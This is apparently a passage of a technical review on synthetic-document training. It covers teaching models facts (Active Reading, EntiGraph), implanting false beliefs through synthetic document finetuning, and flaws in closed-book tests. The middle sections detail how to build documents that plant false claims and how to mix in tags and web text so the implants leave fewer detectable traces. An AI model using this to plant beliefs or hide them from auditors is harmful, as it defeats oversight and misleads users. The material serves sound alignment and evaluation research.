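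The main test used 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. Each had at least one Wikipedia page as a reference. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on those pages or on about four billion words generated from them:

| Training text | Correct answers, closed-book |
|---|---|
| None | 7.42% |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.92% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% |
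| Questions and answers | 47.87% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.25% |

The untrained model scored 65.85% with the right pages in its prompt, so training on the task-specific documents helped about as much as giving it the pages. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scored 90.55% with the pages, which suggests that the smaller model's reading ability limited its open-book score.

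Llama had almost certainly seen these Wikipedia pages in pretraining, so the rise from 16% to 66% does not measure how well a model learns entirely new facts. Some of the gain may come from making facts Llama had already encoded easier to recall. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the general version of Active Reading reached 26.83%, compared with 10.49% for repetition and 44.36% for the model without this training but with the documents in its prompt.

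Active Reading may have beaten question-and-answer text because its documents differed more from one another in wording, although a comparison of four methods can't settle this. Coverage of the answers doesn't seem to explain the result. Lin and colleagues checked 100 test questions and found that every method's documents covered most of them, and that the question-and-answer text covered the most. They left out EntiGraph because Yang and colleagues had found it less effective than question-and-answer text, so it is unclear how Active Reading and EntiGraph would compare on the same test.

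When Lin and colleagues added documents about other Wikipedia pages, the model's recall of the original pages fell substantially. One of these models, when asked who won a certain award in 2010, answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. Training with a much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy. The researchers do not know why the pretraining text helped.

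They then applied the method to six million Wikipedia articles, generated a trillion tokens and trained an eight-billion-parameter model called WikiExpert. It scored 23.5% on the whole of SimpleQA, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama model, 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. WikiExpert's gains on more ordinary questions were small, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. The 66% came from concentrating the training on the few thousand pages that the test was about, and training on all of Wikipedia cannot cover each page as intensively.

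### Which training formats suit which questions

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao and colleagues separate the format of the training text from the amount of information in it. They ran about 4,000 finetuning experiments on two Gemini 1.5 models, with 20, 200 or 4,000 facts at a time. The training texts were encyclopedia-style articles, question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play or worked reasoning problems. The tests included direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multi-step problems.

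Question-answer pairs were among the most effective formats, and articles were among the least effective. Models had particular trouble recalling facts that appeared only as intermediate steps in a worked problem. They were also poor at using new facts in multi-step problems, even when they could state those facts when asked directly and had trained on similar problems. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, so models will tend to score lower on a test of towns' founding years than on a test of which country each town is in, even if the training documents are equally good.

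The advantage of question-answer pairs seems to depend on the amount of text. Zhao and colleagues used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In the Active Reading experiments, question-answer text did well at first, but its results levelled off as the generator produced more. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with 28 million tokens of question-answer text, while EntiGraph needed many more tokens to reach a similar level. But EntiGraph's text was much cheaper to produce. The short question-answer pairs cost over $5,000, mostly because the generator had to process an article again for each small batch.

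Training a model on questions makes a high score harder to interpret as evidence that it can learn a fact from documents, because the model has also practiced the kind of task it is tested on. Researchers who only want a model that answers questions still have good reason to train it this way.

### Whether the generator supplies the answers

A generator might add its own knowledge to the documents. This is plausible for EntiGraph, because GPT-4, which generated the documents, scored 51.3% on QuALITY closed-book. But Llama 3 8B scored 56.22% after training on those documents, so GPT-4's own knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole result. The method also works without a strong generator. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model they were training. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4's documents, but it rose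 at the same rate and exceeded GPT-4's closed-book score after 334 million tokens.

They also checked 150 sentences from GPT-4's documents by hand. About half were matters of interpretation, and the source supported 94% of the rest. The 94% figure comes from only about 70 sentences, which the researchers judged themselves. Even a small error rate means many false statements in 455 million tokens.

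The Active Reading result is stronger evidence on this point. The 66.25% score came from documents that an eight-billion-parameter Llama wrote for a model of the same size. Documents from a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a lower score, 62.26%, so the gain can't have depended on a more knowledgeable generator. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments used random facts, which no generator could have known beforehand.

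A generator might instead write text that closely resembles the test questions. The EntiGraph prompts ask for discussion of entities, not for questions, although GPT-4 may have seen QuALITY, an existing benchmark, in training. After some instruction training, the EntiGraph model could also summarise an article given only its title and author. Its longer summaries covered more of the article's main points and added few false claims, whereas those from a model trained on the original texts mostly added false claims. These summaries would be hard to explain if the EntiGraph model had only learned to pick the right option. For Active Reading, describing the test to the generator raised the SimpleQA score only from 63.33% to 66.25%.

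This objection applies most strongly to PASTA. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training and test questions from the same articles with the same prompt, and it also graded the answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara generated new questions for each test, but these may still have matched training questions. The articles were at most about 500 characters long, so the run that reached 82% had roughly one training question per character, and many test questions must have had near-duplicates in the training set. Abonizio and colleagues suspected the same problem in their TiEBe experiment.

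Training might also improve the way a model answers without teaching it the facts. Training a small model on hundreds of millions of tokens of GPT-4 discussing stories could make it better at multiple-choice questions, even about stories it has never read. A researcher could detect this by using the held-out control from FictionalQA and generating no documents for some of the QuALITY articles.

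## Writing documents for a false fact

Paraphrasing, EntiGraph and Active Reading all start from a real article. A false fact has no real article to start from, so a generator has to write every document from scratch. The model's pretraining data also contains evidence against the claim. For example, a model being taught that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) has probably been trained on thousands of recipes that give 350°F (177°C), and a few sentences to the contrary are unlikely to outweigh them.

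*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce enough documents and includes the cake as one of its examples. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their experiments, 450°F is the *implanted fact*, the false claim that training should make the model hold, and 350°F is the *reference fact*, the true claim that the implanted fact should replace.

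A researcher could instead try to edit the model's weights directly. AlphaEdit, a method that *Believe It or Not* compares with SDF, changes a layer that seems to hold a fact so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. This suits short statements such as a baking temperature. It is harder to use for a story with several connected parts, because each edit needs enough context to make sense alone, and the extra words interfere with the representation being edited.

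### The universe context

If a generator is given only a one-sentence false claim, it might fill in the details differently in each document. For example, given the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it might change the length of a year on Earth in one document and keep it the same in another. The researcher therefore begins with a *universe context*, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.

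*Believe It or Not* includes the full universe context for the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In this world, a Dr. Elena Marconi discovered the effect in 2018, an Oxford institute confirmed it in 14 million trades, and Stanford researchers explained it using brain scans. A Swiss hedge fund then improved its predictions by 23%. A generator can write many different documents from these details without inventing its own.

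In the universe context for the false cake fact, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter. Wang and colleagues write a second universe context for the reference fact, with a 350°F oven and butter at room temperature. They use both contexts to generate test questions.

### From the context to the documents

The generator then works through five steps, with the universe context in its prompt throughout:

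1. **Key facts.** It summarises the claim in short statements, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.
2. **Document types.** For each key fact, it lists kinds of text that might mention it online. For the cake, these could include a cookery-school syllabus and an oven manual.
3. **Document ideas.** It turns each type into specific plans, such as a syllabus for first-year apprentices that explains why the oven must be so hot.
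4. **Documents.** It writes several documents from each plan.
5. **Revision.** It criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents, which is the number that ten key facts would give with 40 document types per fact, 20 ideas per type and five documents per idea. In *Believe It or Not*, the documents averaged about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them came to about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. This is more than ten times as much text for one false claim as EntiGraph used for an average source.

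### Four classes of false fact

Some claims contradict much more of what a model has learned than others do. *Believe It or Not* sorts its 24 claims into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the model has against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | The Assad government crushed an uprising in Syria in December 2024 | No reports of the event |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened, but no general principle |
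| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that a closer look would bring to bear |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The cake claim is classed as egregious, along with the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The cake claim seems far more plausible, since someone might set an oven 100 degrees too hot by mistake. Wang and colleagues also classed the invented dwarf planet MakeMake II as egregiously false, although its discovery was highly plausible to the two Llama models in the LessWrong post before any training. A researcher's classification can therefore be a poor guide to how implausible a claim is to a particular model.

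*Believe It or Not* tested two ways of using the untrained model to measure a claim's plausibility. The model's ratings of each claim from 1 to 10 only weakly predicted how well SDF would work. The probabilities it assigned to the true and false answers in two-option questions were more useful, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. This figure is rough because it comes from only 24 claims, but a researcher can use the untrained model's baseline scores to judge how hard a claim will be to implant.

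Both studies report that SDF implanted all but the most implausible claims, although the results for some claims depended on how the researchers measured belief.

### What makes the documents work

Wang and colleagues found that revising the first drafts helped only modestly once they had fixed a bug in the prompt for writing them. The bug had left out the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it, and revision had been repairing them. Before the fix, in April 2025, they had reported that revision made a drastic difference and that some claims took hold only with it. They added a correction on 20 June. In *Believe It or Not*, one round of revision improved the results, while a second had no effect or made them slightly worse.

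The bug did show how much damage inconsistent documents can do. *Believe It or Not* tests this deliberately, starting with poor documents that contained contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude revised them with a different aim in each version. Making the documents agree with the universe context or state the claim more directly helped substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. The gains would probably have been smaller if the original documents had been better.

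The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Using more prompts made little difference to the model's answers about the claim itself, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that depended on the claim indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a million tokens of paraphrased universe contexts worked about as well as a million tokens of documents when the model had to judge which of two universe contexts was true.

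This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models needed varied biographies to answer even direct questions. They compared varied biographies with a single fixed text, whereas 40,000 paraphrases already vary the wording a great deal. Varying the kind of document seems to matter mostly for applying the fact, so a researcher who asks only direct questions could easily miss the benefit.

The apparent credibility of the source mattered little, although earlier work had suggested that models learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable. It made no difference when the researchers had Claude replace the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, replace them with believable invented ones, or remove them. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

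The documents did not have to look authentic either. The original Llama model rated those on most subjects as highly artificial, yet its answers changed after training on them. Even labeling a document as false at the top had little effect, except on egregious claims. Synthetic documents can also teach true facts. Wang and colleagues compared real documents about news from after their model's cutoff with synthetic documents about the same kind of news. The real ones were about twice as long, so the comparison used equal numbers of tokens, and the two sets worked about equally well.

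Most claims began to affect the model's answers at somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For the same number of training steps, repeating a small set of documents worked as well as using a larger set for the more plausible claims, but less well for egregious ones. One egregious claim was that human reviewers usually skip any code below a comment telling them to ignore it. With 40,000 different documents, 80% of the model's answers to open-ended questions agreed with this claim, compared with 50% for the same amount of training on 2,000 documents.

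### The training recipe

The main experiments in *Believe It or Not* use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained to hold conversations. The model trains on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 documents from C4, a public collection of web text. This training works as in pretraining, but uses LoRA, normally with rank 64.

Each synthetic document also begins with a short tag, which the researchers leave out of the loss. If the document's tokens are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its loss is

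−Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | tag, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs from *t* = 1 to *n*. The model uses the tag to predict the document, but training never rewards it for predicting the tag itself.

A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but did well after ten. So even the smallest adapter had enough capacity for a single claim and mainly needed more training. Wang and colleagues found that full finetuning implanted egregious claims better than LoRA.

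OpenAI's finetuning service accepted only conversations and trained only on the assistant's replies. Wang and colleagues therefore used the tag as the user's message and the whole document as the reply. This implanted the claims more strongly but harmed the model's other abilities more. *Believe It or Not* also tried generated conversations about the claim. These worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides, and less well when it trained only on the assistant's side. But conversations, like question-answer pairs, resemble the test.

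### Why the recipe needs the tag and the web text

Without the tag and the web text, a model tends to bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. One claim in *Believe It or Not* was that advisers to the US drug regulator had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this claim might mention Relyvrio when a user asked about careers in health policy. If a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model might write a scene where a character reviews the drug's trial results.

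This happens because every synthetic document is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by making that subject more likely after any text. Doing so raises the loss on web documents, which are almost always about something else. With the tag, the model can learn to make the subject more likely only after the tag, which doesn't appear in an ordinary conversation. The model still learns the claim from the rest of the document.

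The two measures work best together. Leaving out the web text led to more unwanted mentions, and including the tag in the loss weakened the implanted fact. The researchers also tried excluding the first third of each document from the loss, or a summary placed in front of it, but some of these alternatives also weakened the fact. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 greatly reduced the unwanted mentions but weakened the fact to a similar degree. Even with both measures, models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

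Some models trained without these measures could name the implanted fact when told that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. They named it about as often when told that they had learned something *true*, so it is more likely that they brought up the subject too readily than that they knew the claim was false. Models trained with the tag and the web text could almost never identify the claim in a single reply, although they sometimes found it when a second model questioned them over several turns.

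The wording of the documents can also make the implanted fact easier to detect. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text did, and asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the fact. The researchers recommend checking that the generator does not describe the claim as surprising or unexpected.

In a closed-book test, a model that brings up the fact where it doesn't belong can seem to have learned it, so control questions like the one about penicillin matter here too. For example, a model that answers 450°F to every question about an oven will give the expected answer for the cake but the wrong one for a slow-cooked stew.

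### Traces in the activations

Narrow training also changes a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with the implanted fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports tests on 33 narrowly trained models, 20 of them made with SDF. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they calculated the average difference

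*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after finetuning − *h*ⱼ before finetuning),

where *h*ⱼ is the list of activations at that position.

The researchers interpreted this difference in two ways. First, they used Patchscope, a technique that translates activations into likely words. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, it produced "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". Second, they magnified the difference and added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model began to write about a method of baking cakes.

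When GPT-5 had these results and could ask each model five questions, it identified at least the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results. The gap would probably be smaller for a model with broader training, since ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces.

The researchers suspected overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training data that do not help it elsewhere. To check, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations along *δ* with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions of the synthetic documents in all three models they tested. It improved predictions of ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply. In the Gemma model, predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, but replacing activations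 along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is hard to interpret.

Mixing web text into the synthetic documents removed most of the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web documents from C4. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of synthetic and web documents, GPT-5's average score was no higher than the score given for identifying the broad subject. The implanted fact also became weaker, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Adding 4,000 web documents removed the readable traces from that model but also reduced how often its answers matched the false claim. This reduction was much smaller in Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B.

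Model size alone can't explain this difference, since the Llama and Gemma models are about equally large. *Believe It or Not* reports that the web text and the tag did not strongly affect the 70-billion-parameter Llama's belief in the implanted fact. A mixture that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another, so a researcher who adds more web text needs to test the implanted fact again.

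## Closed-book tests and the shortcuts that inflate them

A researcher can use several kinds of test to check whether a model knows when settlers founded Orrisdene. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees four years and answers with a letter. A cloze test leaves out the list and measures the probability the model assigns to each year as a continuation of the question. A short-answer test compares the model's reply with the correct answer, "1823". In an open-ended test, another language model, called an *LLM judge*, grades the reply as right or wrong.

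All four formats are closed-book, but the same weights can produce very different scores across them. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared the first two formats on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% on the cloze version and 26.6%, close to chance, when it had to give a letter. Mixtral, a stronger model, scored 56.7% on the cloze version and 81.3% with letters.

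### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but the right option may stand out even to someone who hasn't seen the question. WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option biology questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to test models trained with and without documents on the subject. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

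They then showed three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas independent guessing would produce about 20 such cases. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended three months before the questions became public.

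The right answer can be even easier to spot when a language model wrote the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, finetuned a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, and 61% on an imitation of MMLU that a language model had generated from documents. A model that sees the whole question won't necessarily use the same cues, but the result is a reason for caution when testing a planted fact, because a language model usually writes those questions too.

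A researcher who invents the facts can avoid some of this. If the program that chose 1823 also draws the three wrong years from the same range, nothing about the options reveals the answer. When the answers are words, the researcher can use the right answers to other questions as wrong options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a related method that pools the options of several questions into one list and has the model assign one to each question.

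Models also favour certain positions in the list. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges with the questions hidden. It chose A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, mostly because A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. If a model chooses position *j* with frequency *q*ⱼ whatever the options contain, and the right answer is there with frequency *p*ⱼ, its expected score is

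Σ *q*ⱼ *p*ⱼ.

Asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, makes every *p*ⱼ equal to 1/4. A model choosing by position alone then has an expected score of 25%, no matter how often it picks each position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the right answer first and 65.0% with it last. Its average over the four positions was about 36%, so it was also using information from the options themselves.

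### The robust questions and the correction for guessing

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered blind, which left a "robust" subset of 868. They tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the other two were trained after a weak or a strong filter had removed documents on a topic. The strong filter removed more documents.

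| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The strong filter lowered accuracy by 12.88 points on all questions and by 8.52 points on the robust ones, about a third less. Shortcuts may explain some of that difference, but the unfiltered model also scored closer to chance on the robust questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

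To allow for this, suppose a model knows a share *κ* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is *a* = *κ* + (1 − *κ*)/*k*, and solving for *κ* gives

*κ* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so the unfiltered model's 52.79% becomes (0.5279 − 0.25)/0.75, or 37.1%, after correcting for chance. The strong-filter model's 39.91% becomes 19.9%, which is 46% lower. On the robust questions, the corrected score falls by 47%, from 24.3% to 12.9%. By this measure, the filter removed nearly half of the model's above-chance accuracy, whether or not the test includes the shortcut questions.

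The close match is partly luck. Sampling error alone gives the first percentage a margin of roughly 10 points and the second a margin of roughly 20, and the weak filter's corresponding falls are 42% and 51%. The strong filter's published scores are also slightly inconsistent, since its scores on the two subsets imply an overall score of 39.3%, not the published 39.91%. The results still support the conclusion that filtering had a large effect and that shortcuts alone can't account for it.

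The correction works only if a model that doesn't know the answer picks each option equally often. Always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio requires no knowledge of biology but scores 46%, which the formula converts to 28% knowledge. Partial knowledge also inflates the estimate. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and then guesses scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers.

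Blind scores on the robust subset are still above 25%. Llama 3.3's blind score of 54.67% is 696 correct answers. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The strong-filter model scored 34.68% with the questions, only about one point more than Llama 3.3 scored without them. Llama 3.3 is ten times as large and probably knows more biology, which may have helped it judge the options. But the comparison makes it hard to treat the filtered model's points above 25% as knowledge of the answers.

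Stricter filtering of the questions does not solve this. Ovcharov dropped every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of eight blind attempts. Haiku then scored 20.4% blind on the remaining questions, which is below chance because the filter favoured questions it tended to guess wrong. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% blind on the same questions. A "robust" subset therefore protects against the shortcuts used by the models that filtered it, but a stronger model may use others.

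Removing shortcut questions can also remove some that test real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes picking the odd one out from using the options to infer the question, which may require knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, the strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 shortcut questions by 24 points, far more than on the robust ones. If the length and phrasing of the options had been enough to give these answers away, filtering out biology documents should have had less effect. Some of these questions probably require a sense of which biological statements are plausible, so results on both subsets are worth reporting.

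### Cloze scoring

Cloze scoring prevents a model from comparing the options, because it sees only one at a time. If option *i* consists of the tokens *a*ᵢ₁ to *a*ᵢₙ, its length-normalised log probability is

*s*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*a*ᵢⱼ | question, *a*ᵢ₁, …, *a*ᵢ,ⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs from *j* = 1 to *n*. The option with the highest *s*ᵢ counts as the model's answer. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, often divides by the number of characters instead, which is the score labeled "acc_norm" in a popular testing library.

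If an option's total log-probability weren't divided by its number of tokens, long options would usually lose, since every extra token lowers the total. With the division, a long option can win because it contains a predictable phrase. Suppose Orrisdene's founder was "a miller", and the model gives the two tokens of this answer probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. Their logarithms add up to −4.2, an average of −2.1 per token. The tokens of a wrong option, "a captain in the Royal Navy", might have probabilities of 0.3, 0.03, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. This option has a lower total, −8.1, but a higher average, −1.4, so it wins after the division.

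Wording causes another error. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even when they mean the same thing. A model that knows the answer may therefore give little probability to the particular wording in the test. They propose judging each option by how much the question raises its probability. A simple version of the score is

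log *P*(option | question) − log *P*(option),

where the second term is the option's probability without the question. This also stops an option from winning just because it is a common phrase.

For their cloze test, O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 WMDP-Bio questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with the answer "all of the above". On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance. The same models had scored several points above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions, which fits the suspicion that they gained those points by comparing options. Alternatively, cloze scoring may have missed some weak knowledge.

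Chandak and colleagues give reason to take that alternative seriously. They measured how well several test formats agreed with the correctness of a model's written answers to mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26 and cloze only 0.07. Mathematics problems need working out, which cloze scoring doesn't allow, so cloze may do better with simple facts.

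How well a format works also depends on model size. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared test set-ups by how steadily scores rose during pretraining, how clearly they exceeded chance and how consistently they ranked models. With two-billion-parameter models, cloze questions won 76% of their comparisons with other formats, and lettered questions won 20%. With three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%.

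The two formats can even give opposite results on whether a model has improved. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model by storing its weights less precisely. On the same set of questions about spotting false answers, the model's accuracy rose by 9.8 points with length-normalised cloze scoring and fell by 13.6 points with lettered options.

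### Checking for unfamiliarity with the format

A model might score low on a multiple-choice test because it has had too little practice with the format. This was a real possibility for the filtered models, since a filter that removes biology documents may also remove biology quizzes.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the weak-filter model scored lower than the unfiltered model mainly because it lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. They finetuned both models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that their filter flagged. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap stayed just under ten points. If lack of practice were the main cause, the weak-filter model should have gained much more than the unfiltered one. The extra practice probably made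 little difference because both models had already trained on billions of tokens of instructions and example questions.

The check does not rule out shortcuts, since more practice with multiple choice could also make a model better at exploiting them. The researchers also did not repeat the check on the strong-filter model.

### Short answers and exact match

Short-answer questions give the model no options to choose from. *Exact match* grading counts a reply as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A lucky guess is much less likely than in a four-option test.

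Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. For example, "In the spring of 1823" fails if the reference is "1823". A grader could instead accept any reply that contains the reference, but then a model that lists ten years may get credit if one of them is correct.

Exact match is more likely to reject a correct description than a correct name, because a description can be worded in more ways. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts and tested it with the name and description in the same order as in the training text. The model scored 96.7% when the answer was a name but 50.0% when it was a description, a difference they attribute partly to exact match. A researcher who uses exact match to compare two kinds of fact may therefore be comparing how many ways the answers can be phrased.

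Refusals also lower the score, as in the test on invented events from 2030 to 2035. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately is better, but automatic refusal counts can be badly wrong. Abbas and colleagues tested a program that searched the first 200 characters of each response for 30 common phrases. It found only 33% of the refusals that human annotators had identified. It missed some because of a curly apostrophe and others because the refusal followed a long preamble. The sample deliberately included extra cases of both kinds, but the program found only 60% of the refusals even among the other responses. Fixing both faults raised the share found in the whole sample to 80%.

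In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can avoid refusals by comparing the model's probabilities for the four answer letters and taking the highest. This records a guess even when the model's written answer would have been "I don't know."

### Open answers and LLM judges

An LLM judge can accept "in the spring of 1823" and reject a list of ten years, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has the reference answer. In Chandak and colleagues' mathematics test, the large model DeepSeek-V3 had an agreement of 0.72 with the true grades when it judged answers without a reference, and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. When judges had no reference, most of their mistakes on harder science and general-knowledge questions were accepting wrong answers. A judge needs the reference to grade answers about an invented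 fact, such as when settlers founded Orrisdene, because it has no other way to tell which answer is right.

The question must also have one right answer. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions they took from two multiple-choice sets, mainly because it was unclear without the options what kind of answer was wanted. They did not test whether a model could get credit from the judge by being vague or giving several answers.

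Even a good judge makes some errors, and their effect is easy to calculate. Let *π* be the true share of correct answers. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and *c* its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. As Abbas and colleagues set out, the measured score is

*m* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*).

If *s* and *c* are both 0.95, a model with 40% of its answers correct gets a measured score of 41%. That error is small, but a model with none correct gets 5%, which matters a great deal to someone trying to show that a fact is gone. The correction for guessing is a special case of the same formula. Multiple-choice grading accepts every correct answer, so *s* = 1, and a model guessing blindly among *k* options gets credit for one in *k* of the questions it can't answer, so *c* = 1 − 1/*k*.

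When *s* and *c* are the same before and after training, the judge's errors shrink the measured change but cannot create one. If training alters how the model writes, however, *s* and *c* can shift and produce a change in score without any learning. Suppose a model knows nothing before or after training, but its replies become longer and more confident, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.98 to 0.90. The score then rises from 2% to 10%. To catch this, a researcher needs to grade a sample of answers from both the untrained and the trained model by hand.

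### The direction of the question

A well-graded question can still miss a stored fact by asking for it the wrong way round. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the *reversal curse*. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". There were 30 facts in each order, with 30 paraphrases of each, and every paraphrase kept the order of the original. Exact-match accuracy was as follows:

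| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so strict grading does not explain the zeros. Training it on descriptions of other celebrities in both orders, name first and description first, did not help either.

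One simple explanation is that next-word training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington trains the model to predict the film after the name, but never the name after the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. After training in one direction only, the block of weights that would have to store the reverse link is still zero.

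Berglund and colleagues also found an asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named correctly, it could name their famous child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have declined some questions about private individuals. But Llama models not trained to refuse requests also named parents much more reliably than children.

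Later work reduced the problem by changing the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the backward version. The models did much better on reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given ordinary next-word training still scored close to 0% on four sets of reversed questions. When they instead trained a four-billion-parameter model to restore words hidden from a passage, it correctly answered 45.0% of the reversed celebrity questions. Accuracy fell back to zero when the training never hid the name.

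The model's activations for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart even after this training. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored the two separately, although their probes could detect only linear relationships between them. If so, a correct answer in one direction is weak evidence that the model can answer in the other.

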